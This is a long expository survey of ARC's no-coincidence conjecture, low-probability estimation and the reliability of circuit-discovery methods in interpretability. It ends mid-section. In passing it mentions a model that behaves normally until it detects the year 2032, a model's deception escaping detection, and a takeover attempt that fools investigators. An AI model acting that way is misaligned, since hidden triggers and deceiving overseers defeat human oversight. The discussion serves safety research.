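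### The no-coincidence conjecture

The belief that there is always a reason comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose "no-coincidence principle" holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has one. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are logic circuits, whose gates act on bits, rather than the groups of neurons called circuits in earlier sections. A circuit is reversible if each gate's output determines its input, as with a NOT gate. A reversible circuit with 3n wires therefore permutes the 2^(3n) possible strings of 3n bits, meaning that no two inputs produce the same output.

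The coincidence, called property P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. To see how unlikely this is, we can treat the circuit as a completely random shuffle:

- There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free.
- Each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n).
- The probability that none of them does is about (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)). Since (1 − 1/N)^N is close to 1/e for large N, this is about e^(−2^n).

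With n = 20, about a million of these inputs should produce an output ending in 20 zeros, and the probability that none does is about 10^(−455,000). ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each acting on three wires. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so even if we tried them all, we would not expect to find one that had property P by luck.

Yet some circuits do have it. One example flips every bit, so an input ending in n zeros always gives an output ending in n ones. The conjecture says that every circuit with property P has some structure like this, and that someone could describe the structure briefly enough for a fast program to check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time algorithm, the verifier, that reads a circuit and an "advice string" and either accepts or rejects. It meets two conditions:

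- For every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

ARC arrived at reversible circuits after simpler versions failed. In the first version, the coincidence was that an ordinary logic circuit outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could test this well enough without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output on every input, so the coincidence was not surprising.

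### Why 99% is easier than 100%

The second condition lets the verifier make mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Property P then depends only on the scrambled wires. They have 2^n input patterns that end in n zeros, and the circuit maps each one to an output that also ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). On average this happens for one pattern, so the chance that it happens for none, and the circuit has P, rises to about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier may be unable to tell which of these circuits have P. It can accept them all, including those without P, if the advice identifies the untouched wires, because hardly any random circuits have this structure.

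If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, the verifier would have to accept exactly the circuits with property P. That would imply NP = coNP, because deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard. The hardness proof is a short reduction from deciding whether a formula has no solution.

Take a formula F with n true/false variables, and divide the 3n wires into three blocks, x, y and z, of n bits each. The circuit never changes x or y. If x is a solution of F, it leaves z alone as well, and otherwise it flips every bit of z. This is reversible, since running the circuit twice restores the input. Here is what happens to inputs ending in zeros when n is 2 and F means "exactly one of the two variables is true":

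| x | Is x a solution of F? | z before | z after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | no | 00 | 11 |
| 01 | yes | 00 | 00 |
| 10 | yes | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | no | 00 | 11 |

The two solutions give outputs ending in zeros, so this circuit lacks property P. If F had no solution, every row would end in 11 and the circuit would have the property. The circuit therefore has property P exactly when F is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote on the reduction mistakenly has "satisfiable".) A verifier that never made mistakes would give short, checkable evidence that a formula has no solution, so NP would equal coNP.

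ARC doesn't believe that NP = coNP, but the reduction is not evidence against the 99% version. The circuits it produces leave two thirds of their wires unchanged, so the verifier can accept them without any information about F. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so the exact figure may not matter much.

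### Is the conjecture true?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. An outright refutation would be a major result because it would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP. This follows because if NP equalled coNP, a faultless verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. A refutation that relied on an unproved assumption, such as the security of a type of encryption, would be less significant. ARC doubts that a proof is possible. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms may not rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

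The evidence in favour is thin. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher reports that small random circuits with property P had very obvious structure. In another comment, ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

One sceptic there appeals to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that many facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. ARC accepts this for unsurprising facts. If we look at a thousand programs for something that happens 1% of the time, we should find about ten cases, and none of them needs a reason. Property P is different because it is too unlikely for any circuit to have it by luck. This answers the objection about luck, but a circuit could also have property P because of a structure too complicated to describe in polynomial length,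 and the probability calculation doesn't exclude that.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a step towards a version for neural networks, in which the coincidence is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, as they are for a random shuffle. They found that very wide, deep networks with a natural choice of settings have this property exactly when the neurons' activation function is nonlinear and its average is zero for inputs drawn from a bell curve. The most common activation function, which replaces negative inputs with zero, has an average of about 0.4, so outputs on different inputs become increasingly alike in deeper layers. Subtracting the average from each neuron's output fixes this.

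Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models. That claim is too strong, because one inexplicable circuit of each size would make the conjecture false, and such circuits could be so rare that training never finds them. If the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that advice exists, and finding it could take exponential time.

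### Competing with random samples

The conjecture is about a yes/no property, but ARC's main application requires a numerical estimate. Suppose a program, perhaps a team of AI models, can inspect a model's outputs and mark the catastrophic ones. ARC would like to estimate how often the model produces such outputs and train it until the estimate is low enough. Random testing is of little use if catastrophic outputs are rare. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

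Knowing a model's structure can make it easier to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophic output. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If we know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply the chances and get 10^(−18). Finding this by random testing would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating the three chances separately takes about 3 million, according to ARC.

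That figure is optimistic, since in a million runs each condition would occur only once on average, and more than a third of the time it would not occur at all. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take something like 300 million runs, still far fewer than 10^18. The more important assumption is that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

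ARC's matching sampling principle generalises the idea. It says that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every network of that type an explanation about as long as the list of its weights, such that the estimator can use the explanation to find the network's average output. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

- It takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
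- Its squared error is at most what we would expect from averaging those runs.
- It is mechanistic.

Under this setup, the estimator could succeed with an explanation that just states the average. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a question and a random part. The estimator must do well on average over random questions, using the same explanation for all of them.

The principle is limited to matching random testing because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. For example, a network's output might depend on only ten of its 100 input bits, in no particular pattern. The explanation can identify the ten bits, but the estimator must still check all 1,024 combinations of those bits. With time for only 512, it would do only slightly better than random testing. ARC expects far larger gains on trained networks, which have much more structure.

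An explanation that takes too long to find would be useless in practice. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm therefore tracks the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it, taking no more time than training does, up to a constant factor. If the two took equally long, the total computation would double.

The hardness theorems do not rule any of this out. Computing a perceptron's exact average over all on/off inputs is #P-hard, but random testing gives a good approximation. Rare events are still hard to estimate. For example, a network can check whether its input solves a formula with 300 variables. On a random input, it outputs 1 with probability 2^(−300) if the formula has one solution and with probability zero if it has none. An estimator that could always distinguish these cases would solve satisfiability. The principle doesn't require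 this, since random testing couldn't do it either.

### Results on random networks

ARC has had the most success with networks and formulas chosen at random. By late 2025, it had mechanistic methods that competed with random testing at estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. Computing either quantity exactly is #P-hard in the worst case.

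The main result is an algorithm from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). It estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running any inputs through the network. If a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives its average output as about 0.4. A neuron in the next layer adds up hundreds of these outputs, so its total input also roughly follows a bell curve, with a mean and variance determined by the weights. The algorithm repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the network's output.

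The approximation is imperfect because neurons in one layer share the same inputs. The algorithm therefore also tracks how pairs, triples and larger groups of neurons vary together, using statistics called cumulants. Tracking groups of up to K neurons reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width of the network, but increasing K requires more computation.

Wu and colleagues proved that for networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed depth, their best algorithm is faster than random testing by a factor of n at sufficiently high accuracy. In experiments with standard neurons and a width of 256, the advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and between 10-fold and 100-fold with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm began to perform worse than random testing when it tracked groups of four.

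The algorithm did especially well on rare events. In one experiment, it estimated how often an output neuron's total exceeded a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, its typical error was under 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. That many test runs would almost always have missed such an event, so the sensible estimate from them would have been zero.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that the methods still break down as networks get deeper, and invites outsiders to improve on them for networks with eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the contest moved to 32 layers in June and offers more than $150,000 in prizes overall. Contestants may use random testing if it works better.

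### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

The methods above rely on a network's weights being random, but a random network does nothing useful. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The small network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect the estimates got worse as the weights became less random.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results on trained networks come mostly from tiny models. *AlgZoo* (2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts such a network as explained when someone can estimate its accuracy mechanistically.

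The smallest network ARC describes has 10 weights, reads two numbers and has to find the smaller one. ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, and the network applies a simple linear rule in each. The rule can give the wrong answer only in a sliver where the two numbers are almost equal. They used the size of this sliver to estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The estimate took a handful of calculations, while random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

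To decide whether they fully understood the network, they added up how surprising their findings were. They counted 14 bits of surprise from checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 from comparing the rules in four of the regions, and about 22 from finding two pairs of numbers almost equal. The total was about 40 bits, and training plausibly applied at least that much selection to the weights. This method would fail in a deep network because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

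ARC says it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, though this took shortcuts based on approximate symmetries. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest while leaving one number out. They also built a larger network by hand that uses this idea and is right 99% of the time. This would be a respectable explanation by the standards of most circuit research, but 11 of the 16 hidden neurons remain mostly unexplained, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

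ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training adjusts only the second layer of weights. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on these, but not a solution. For larger models, it plans to start from an estimator that works on random weights and adapt it after every training step.

### Scrambled programs

A deeper reason to watch the training is that the finished network could be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no polynomial-time algorithm can extract more from the code than from running it. A neural network is a program, so if someone scrambled its weights in this way, studying them would reveal nothing that its inputs and outputs did not. Winer writes that standard mechanistic analysis would then be hopeless in the worst case.

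The no-coincidence conjecture could still be true, because it requires only that useful advice exist. For a scrambled program, the advice might include the original program and a record of the scrambling. Nobody could efficiently work this out from the scrambled version alone, but someone who watched the scrambling could write it down. ARC hopes to do the same with training by noting each piece of structure as it forms in the weights.

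This answer requires access to the training, so it offers little to someone who downloads a finished model from a developer they don't trust. It also leaves open what to write down. A complete record of training would be enormous, and a very short one may be too slow to use. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in the network, but computing the weights from them means repeating the whole training. He suggests that good advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

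These are early ideas, and Winer calls many of them half-baked. ARC has no good way to encode structure and does not know in general what an estimator should do with it. Winer admits that ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem that requires using structure, and he says continued failure would be a huge red flag. ARC's successes with random networks do not help much here, because those networks have no learned structure to describe.

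### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he says ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, and he puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

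To support the first bet, Christiano points to mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computation. Machine learning is the exception. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can predict the figure by analysing how the model works. He thinks neural networks differ from these other cases only in being much more complex.

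The second bet is that explaining something is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the usual training method, now discovers far more complicated behaviour, so perhaps it can find the explanations too. The historical record is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because mathematicians choose what to study and, as the sceptic who cited Wolfram argues, they prefer questions with attractive answers. Nobody selected the inner workings of a language model in this way, so they may be harder to explain.

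Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He considers the work worthwhile because he also sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC's approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He writes in the comments that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

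### Facts about the world and facts about the model

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left "very skeptical of the viability of their agenda". One of his main objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) is that some of what a network knows has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write, so an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But an explanation that can include brute facts might also include "the model always behaves nicely when asked", and taking that for granted could leave a model's deception undetected.

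Jacob Hilton, who leads ARC's research with Christiano, conceded in reply that no realistic application can avoid this problem, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. Christiano's answer in 2026 is to accept only facts about the data as brute facts, which need no explanation, and to explain everything the model computes from them. A method that favors simple facts would accept that "Obama" follows "Barack" in text, but not that "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. In a self-contained setting such as chess, there would be no brute facts. An estimator should be able to work out how much losing its queen lowers a program's chances, and do so more efficiently than by playing out games.

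This draws a clearer line than ARC had in 2025, but it also makes ARC's goal more ambitious, because ARC can no longer dismiss an awkward result in a purely computational setting as a brute fact. Christiano thinks ARC could test the idea fairly quickly once it can explain networks in such settings, which it can't yet do.

Even if both bets succeeded, another objection would remain. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that whether a model serves people's intentions depends on what they meant and on the situation, and that these facts are not in the weights. The same action can be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another. Christiano agrees in part. ARC's estimator would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. It might instead estimate the probability that "something would look horribly wrong if we investigated this incident", which should jump when a takeover attempt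 begins. This approach fails if the model can also deceive the investigators, a case that Christiano says will take further philosophical work. Someone also has to define what counts as going wrong, which Winer considers the most neglected part of ARC's research.

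## When the answer of a heuristic method can be trusted

Almost every circuit that researchers have reported in a language model comes from a heuristic method, which is fast but can be wrong. The views in the last four sections differ first on how far to trust such circuits. Google DeepMind's team accepts a method if it helps with a task, and people who think trained networks are easy to interpret expect heuristic methods to give answers close to the best ones. Hadad and colleagues want a proof. ARC doesn't ask for a proof, but it doesn't want to rely on test examples either.

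### Removing one connection at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated a search that researchers had done by hand, for the connections in a model that produce a given behavior. In one example, a task called Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The aim is to find which of the model's roughly 32,000 connections between attention heads and perceptron layers are responsible. The method removes a connection by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which the first year puts no limit on the second.

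The method, automated circuit discovery, works as follows:

1. Start with all the connections and go through the model's parts from the output back to the input.
2. At each part, remove one incoming connection and measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the full model's, averaged over many prompts.
3. If the removal increased this distance by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
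4. Repeat until every connection has had its turn.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For Greater-Than, the method kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The result included all five types of component in their circuit.

The method's result depends on the threshold, the corrupted prompts, the distance measure and, in one experiment, the order in which the method tried the connections. The method also tends to miss parts of the model that make the right answer less likely. In a task called indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small has to finish a sentence with one of two names, and a few attention heads lower the probability of the correct one. The method found these heads only when the threshold was very small.

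The threshold limits the error of each step but puts no useful limit on the total. With a threshold of 0.01, 32,000 removals could in principle add up to a distance of 320. Even a circuit that gave all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would be at most 11 away from the full model. But we can measure the actual distance by running the finished circuit on the prompts, so we don't have to rely on this limit.

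Adolfi and colleagues consider this method well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which have at least one part known to be indispensable. Because it runs in polynomial time, they think it unlikely to solve the queries they proved hard, such as finding a minimal circuit within a size limit. They use this to explain why the circuits it finds often fail on new inputs and vary with its settings.

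Because the method runs in polynomial time, it must fail on some networks unless P = NP, but this doesn't show that it fails on GPT-2. The method also doesn't have to find a circuit below a given size, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit of any size. Their positive claim is more useful because it is about a property that a fast method can achieve.

### Whether a heuristic solves the same problem

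Cognitive scientists faced this difficulty earlier. Some theorists who proposed that the mind solves a certain problem, and then learned that the problem is NP-hard, replied that people must use a heuristic. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that this reply fails.

One of their examples is a theory that people decide what to believe by satisfying as many constraints between statements as possible. Finding the best set of beliefs is NP-hard, so any fast heuristic will sometimes return a different set. In those cases the theory and the heuristic predict different outcomes, and no observation can confirm both. The heuristic also can't explain how people find the best set, because it doesn't always find it. It exactly solves a different problem, whose correct answers are defined as whatever the heuristic returns.

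van Rooij and her co-authors consider several ways out. Someone might say that the heuristic makes only a few mistakes. But if it failed on only a finite number of inputs, we could store the right answers for those inputs in a table, and the table and the heuristic together would be a fast exact algorithm.

We also can't expect a fast heuristic to always return a circuit close to a smallest faithful one. Suppose its circuit always differed from a smallest faithful circuit in at most three neurons. In a network of 300 neurons, only about 4.5 million sets of neurons are that close to the returned one. A computer could test them all and keep the smallest faithful one, so we would again have a fast exact algorithm for an NP-hard problem. For the same reason, we can't expect that one of ten fast heuristics will always be right. If at least one always found a smallest faithful circuit, we could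 run all ten and keep the smallest faithful result.

The theorist can also say that only the inputs people actually encounter are relevant. van Rooij and colleagues accept this if the theorist specifies those inputs and shows that the problem is tractable for them. But then the theory is about a different, tractable problem, and the theorist doesn't need to appeal to a heuristic. Others have replied that people only behave as if they solved the hard problem. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examined the five most sensible versions of this reply and concluded that none avoids the difficulty.

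Only part of the argument applies to interpretability. A cognitive theory is a claim about what the mind computes, so a heuristic that computes something else contradicts the theory. Finding the smallest faithful circuit is a goal researchers set, and the network never solves that problem. A heuristic that fails to find the smallest faithful circuit therefore doesn't contradict any claim about the network, and the circuit it returns may still be useful.

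The hardness argument does apply to what researchers claim about their results. If a circuit with 68 connections passes a faithfulness test, researchers can say that those connections are enough for the tested prompts. Claiming that the model needs all 68, or that no smaller circuit would be enough, requires solving a problem that the heuristic method did not solve.

Van Rooij and her co-authors recommend revising the problem until it is tractable, and proving that it is, because intuition can mislead. As far as anyone knows, satisfiability stays intractable even if the answer only has to be right more often than a coin toss. But if each condition has at most two variables, a fast algorithm always gives the exact answer. The quasi-minimal query is a revision of this kind. The view that trained networks are easy to search resembles the defence about relevant inputs, and it likewise needs a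 description of those networks that explains why they are easy. The objection does not apply to satisfiability solvers, because their answers are right whenever they finish.

### Three reasons to believe an answer

We can trust a heuristic's answer if a theorem limits its error, if we can check the answer itself, or if the method has done well on cases where we already know the answer. What we claim about the circuit determines which of these is available.

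| Claim | Proven limit on the error | Check of the finished circuit | Record on known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local faithfulness | Not needed | One run of the circuit and the network per input | Not needed |
| Minimality | Theorems rule out most useful limits on size | Easy for single parts, but no short proof is known in general that no smaller circuit exists | Often the only support |
| Global faithfulness | Available only for the failure rate on random inputs | coNP-complete | Weak, because rare failures may not show up |

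Local faithfulness is the easy case. The test for it is the same whether the circuit came from a careful search or a lucky guess.

Random testing can extend this to most inputs of the same kind. If a circuit agrees with the network on 300 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of such prompts, because a circuit with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. This holds only for prompts of the same kind, and only if nobody used the test prompts to choose the circuit. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in a million cases would take a proof over all inputs, like the certificates that Hadad and colleagues compute for small regions.

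To check whether a circuit is minimal, we can test each part once to see whether it can be removed on its own. But to show that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network, we have to prove that the answer to an NP-complete question is "no". When a solver can't do this, we have to judge the heuristic by how well it did on cases where the answer is known, which is only relevant if those cases resemble the new one.

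### What tests of published circuits found

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should each have about an even chance of scoring higher than the other.
- **Independence:** After the circuit's removal, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
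- **Minimality:** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a random extra connection usually does.

Two of the six circuits were in transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had found the other four by analyzing trained models. The circuit for continuing a repeated sequence failed only the equivalence test, the circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only the minimality test, and the circuits for Greater-Than and indirect object identification failed all three.

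The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that scores slightly lower than the model on every prompt fails it. The minimality results are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the other circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Still, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so the original researchers had found connections that matter for the task.

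Later work compares methods instead of single circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) had each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and measured how far each circuit's faithfulness was from the full model's. A method's score is the average of these differences over all sizes, which is 0 for a perfect method and was about 0.7 for random circuits. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on indirect object identification in four language models, but 0.22 on difficult school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B.

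These averages are less informative about small circuits, because circuits with up to 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the range of sizes. A method could fail completely at all of those sizes and still score below 0.02 if its larger circuits were perfect. The 68 connections for Greater-Than are about 0.2% of GPT-2's total, so the circuits people most want to read hardly affect the score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that the score also penalizes a method for correctly finding parts that work against the right answer, because adding them makes its circuits less faithful.

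Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. They measured how often a method ranks a connection from that circuit above one from outside it, which would happen half the time by chance. The best method did so 81% of the time. Exact patching, which measures the true effect of removing each connection separately, did so only 28% of the time. They suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effect of removing one connection can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many together.

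### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A good search helps little if the score it relies on is wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four methods, including automated circuit discovery, 30 times on each of 14 tasks, and compared circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. Then they counted how often the circuit gave the model's answer (or, for Greater-Than, a valid year) on 100 other prompts.

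On the four tasks with ordinary language models, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, and in 20.6% for automated circuit discovery. Most of these mistakes were small. On average, the circuit with the better score did worse by one or two prompts in a hundred, so chance may account for some of them. Ranking circuits by a distance between probabilities can also give a different order from ranking them by a count of matching answers, without either being wrong.

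The mistakes were much more serious when Geng and colleagues replaced the discarded signals with zeros. In an experiment with edited versions of the published Greater-Than circuit, the score ranked the worse of two circuits higher 53% of the time, by 26 points on average. The researchers attribute this to the remaining parts receiving unnatural signals. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent mistakes they selected.

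Published circuits can also be a poor standard to measure against. The published circuit for indirect object identification matched the model's answer on 99% of new prompts, but the one for Python documentation did so on only 34%. On average, three of the four methods found better circuits than the published ones. Conmy and colleagues had already warned that hand-made circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones.

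### Several right answers

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search completely. They trained one, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in all.

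The median number of explanations grew quickly with network size, from 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation. The totals somewhat overstate how much the explanations disagree, because a circuit with one spare connection counts as a different circuit. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

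Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available evidence cannot determine it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with two neurons that copy the same switch, either of which is a faithful circuit by itself. Preferring the simpler circuit does not help to choose between them, because the two are interchangeable.

A richer question requires the explanation to also predict what happens when we set one of the neurons by hand. With the switch on, turning off the first neuron leaves the network's output at 1, but a circuit made up of only that neuron predicts 0. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every such case correctly. Without this requirement, even a perfect algorithm for finding the smallest circuit would return only one of the two neurons.

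### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

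The paper describes a similar problem with probes, simple classifiers used to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 100 copies with random weights. A random network scrambles the words of a review but preserves some of their information, which a probe can use.

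Some results pass this comparison. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, and probes for the location of places did so on the last layers of another model. Fewer than 100 copies can be enough. If a trained network scores higher than each of 20 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

Conmy and colleagues ran a similar control for circuits. All the methods they tried found more faithful circuits in the trained network than in one with reset weights, but two competing methods also had some success on the reset network. A circuit found in the reset network may still be faithful, since a random network also computes something, and part of it may be enough to reproduce the result. But it would be wrong to present that circuit as a mechanism the network had learned.

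### Which failures are due to hardness

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts interpretability failures into four kinds. The data may be too noisy, every explanation of the permitted type may fit badly, several may fit equally well, or researchers may measure something other than what they claim. Computational hardness would be a fifth kind, in which one explanation is clearly best but no fast method finds it. To identify it, we can ask whether the failure would disappear if a program could instantly return the smallest faithful circuit.

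Better search algorithms would not fix most of the failures above. Méloux and colleagues already searched their networks completely, so a better algorithm would not reduce the number of explanations. Random networks also have smallest faithful circuits, and a perfect search would find those too. Where a score ranks the worse of two circuits higher, a perfect search could even do harm, because it would find whichever circuit gains the most from the flaw in the score.

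A perfect search would remove the superfluous connections in published circuits, but finding them doesn't require one. Shi and colleagues found them by ranking the connections by their effect and removing the least important first, which is fast. Adolfi and colleagues cite this study to support their worst-case analysis, but it mainly shows that people had not pruned their circuits thoroughly.

The poor result of exact patching is closer to what the theorems describe. In the earlier friendship network, too, the value of keeping one neuron depends on which others we keep. But faster methods did much better on the same model, so the result doesn't show that the model was hard to search.

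To show that computational hardness limits fast methods on trained networks, researchers would have to know the size of the smallest circuit and show that fast methods find circuits that exceed this size by a growing margin as networks get larger. Hadad and colleagues have come closest so far, with an experiment on a network of 34 neurons. Some of the circuits they found with a simple greedy search matched a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit.

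## What makes an explanation tractable

The four views also disagree about what to demand of an explanation. All of them want it to be tractable, but the word can refer to four different costs:

- finding the explanation
- stating it, which depends on its length
- checking that it is true of the network
- using it to answer a new question about the network

An explanation can be cheap in some of these ways and hopelessly expensive in others.

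### Three explanations of one network

One network mentioned in an earlier section has 30 neurons in one hidden layer and outputs 1 if an odd number of its 30 input bits are ones. Every hidden neuron adds up the bits to get S, the number of ones. The first neuron passes on S, the second S − 1, the third S − 2, and so on down to S − 29, with negative results set to zero. The output neuron multiplies the first value by 1 and the others alternately by −2 and 2, then adds them up. If three bits are ones, the output is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. If four are, it is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0.

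We could explain this network with a table that lists the output for each of the 2^30 possible inputs, a list of its 961 weights and constants, or the one-line rule that the output is 1 if an odd number of input bits are 1.

| Cost | Table of 2^30 rows | List of weights | One-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding it | 2^30 runs of the network | None, because we already have it | 31 runs if we suspect this kind of rule, otherwise no general method |
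| Stating it | 134 megabytes | About 4 kilobytes | One sentence |
| Checking it | 2^30 runs | Comparing two files | Up to 2^30 runs |
| Using it to predict one output | Looking up a row | 930 multiplications | Counting the ones |
| Using it to find how many inputs give 1 | Adding up a billion rows | #P-hard for networks in general | Half of them, with no calculation |

At a million runs a second, 2^30 runs take 18 minutes. A full table for a similar network with 60 bits would take about 36,000 years to compute. The list of weights would grow to 3,721 numbers, and the rule would stay the same length.

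The rule is easy to find only if we already suspect that the answer depends on whether some group of bits contains an odd number of ones. We can then run the network on all zeros and on the 30 inputs with a single one to see which bits belong to the group. Without this idea, the data are of little help. The answer still depends on the remaining bit after we fix any 29 of them, so a program that looks for bits correlated with the output will find none.

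The rule is easy to check for this network because all its input weights are 1. The output therefore depends only on S, which has 31 possible values, so running the network once for each value proves the rule. Training would probably not produce such regular weights, and without them this shortcut fails.

For networks in general, the check is coNP-complete, because we can add neurons that flip the answer whenever the input satisfies a given 3-SAT formula. The rule is still one line long and easy to use, but confirming it is as hard as proving that no input satisfies the formula.

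### Which costs the existing accounts limit

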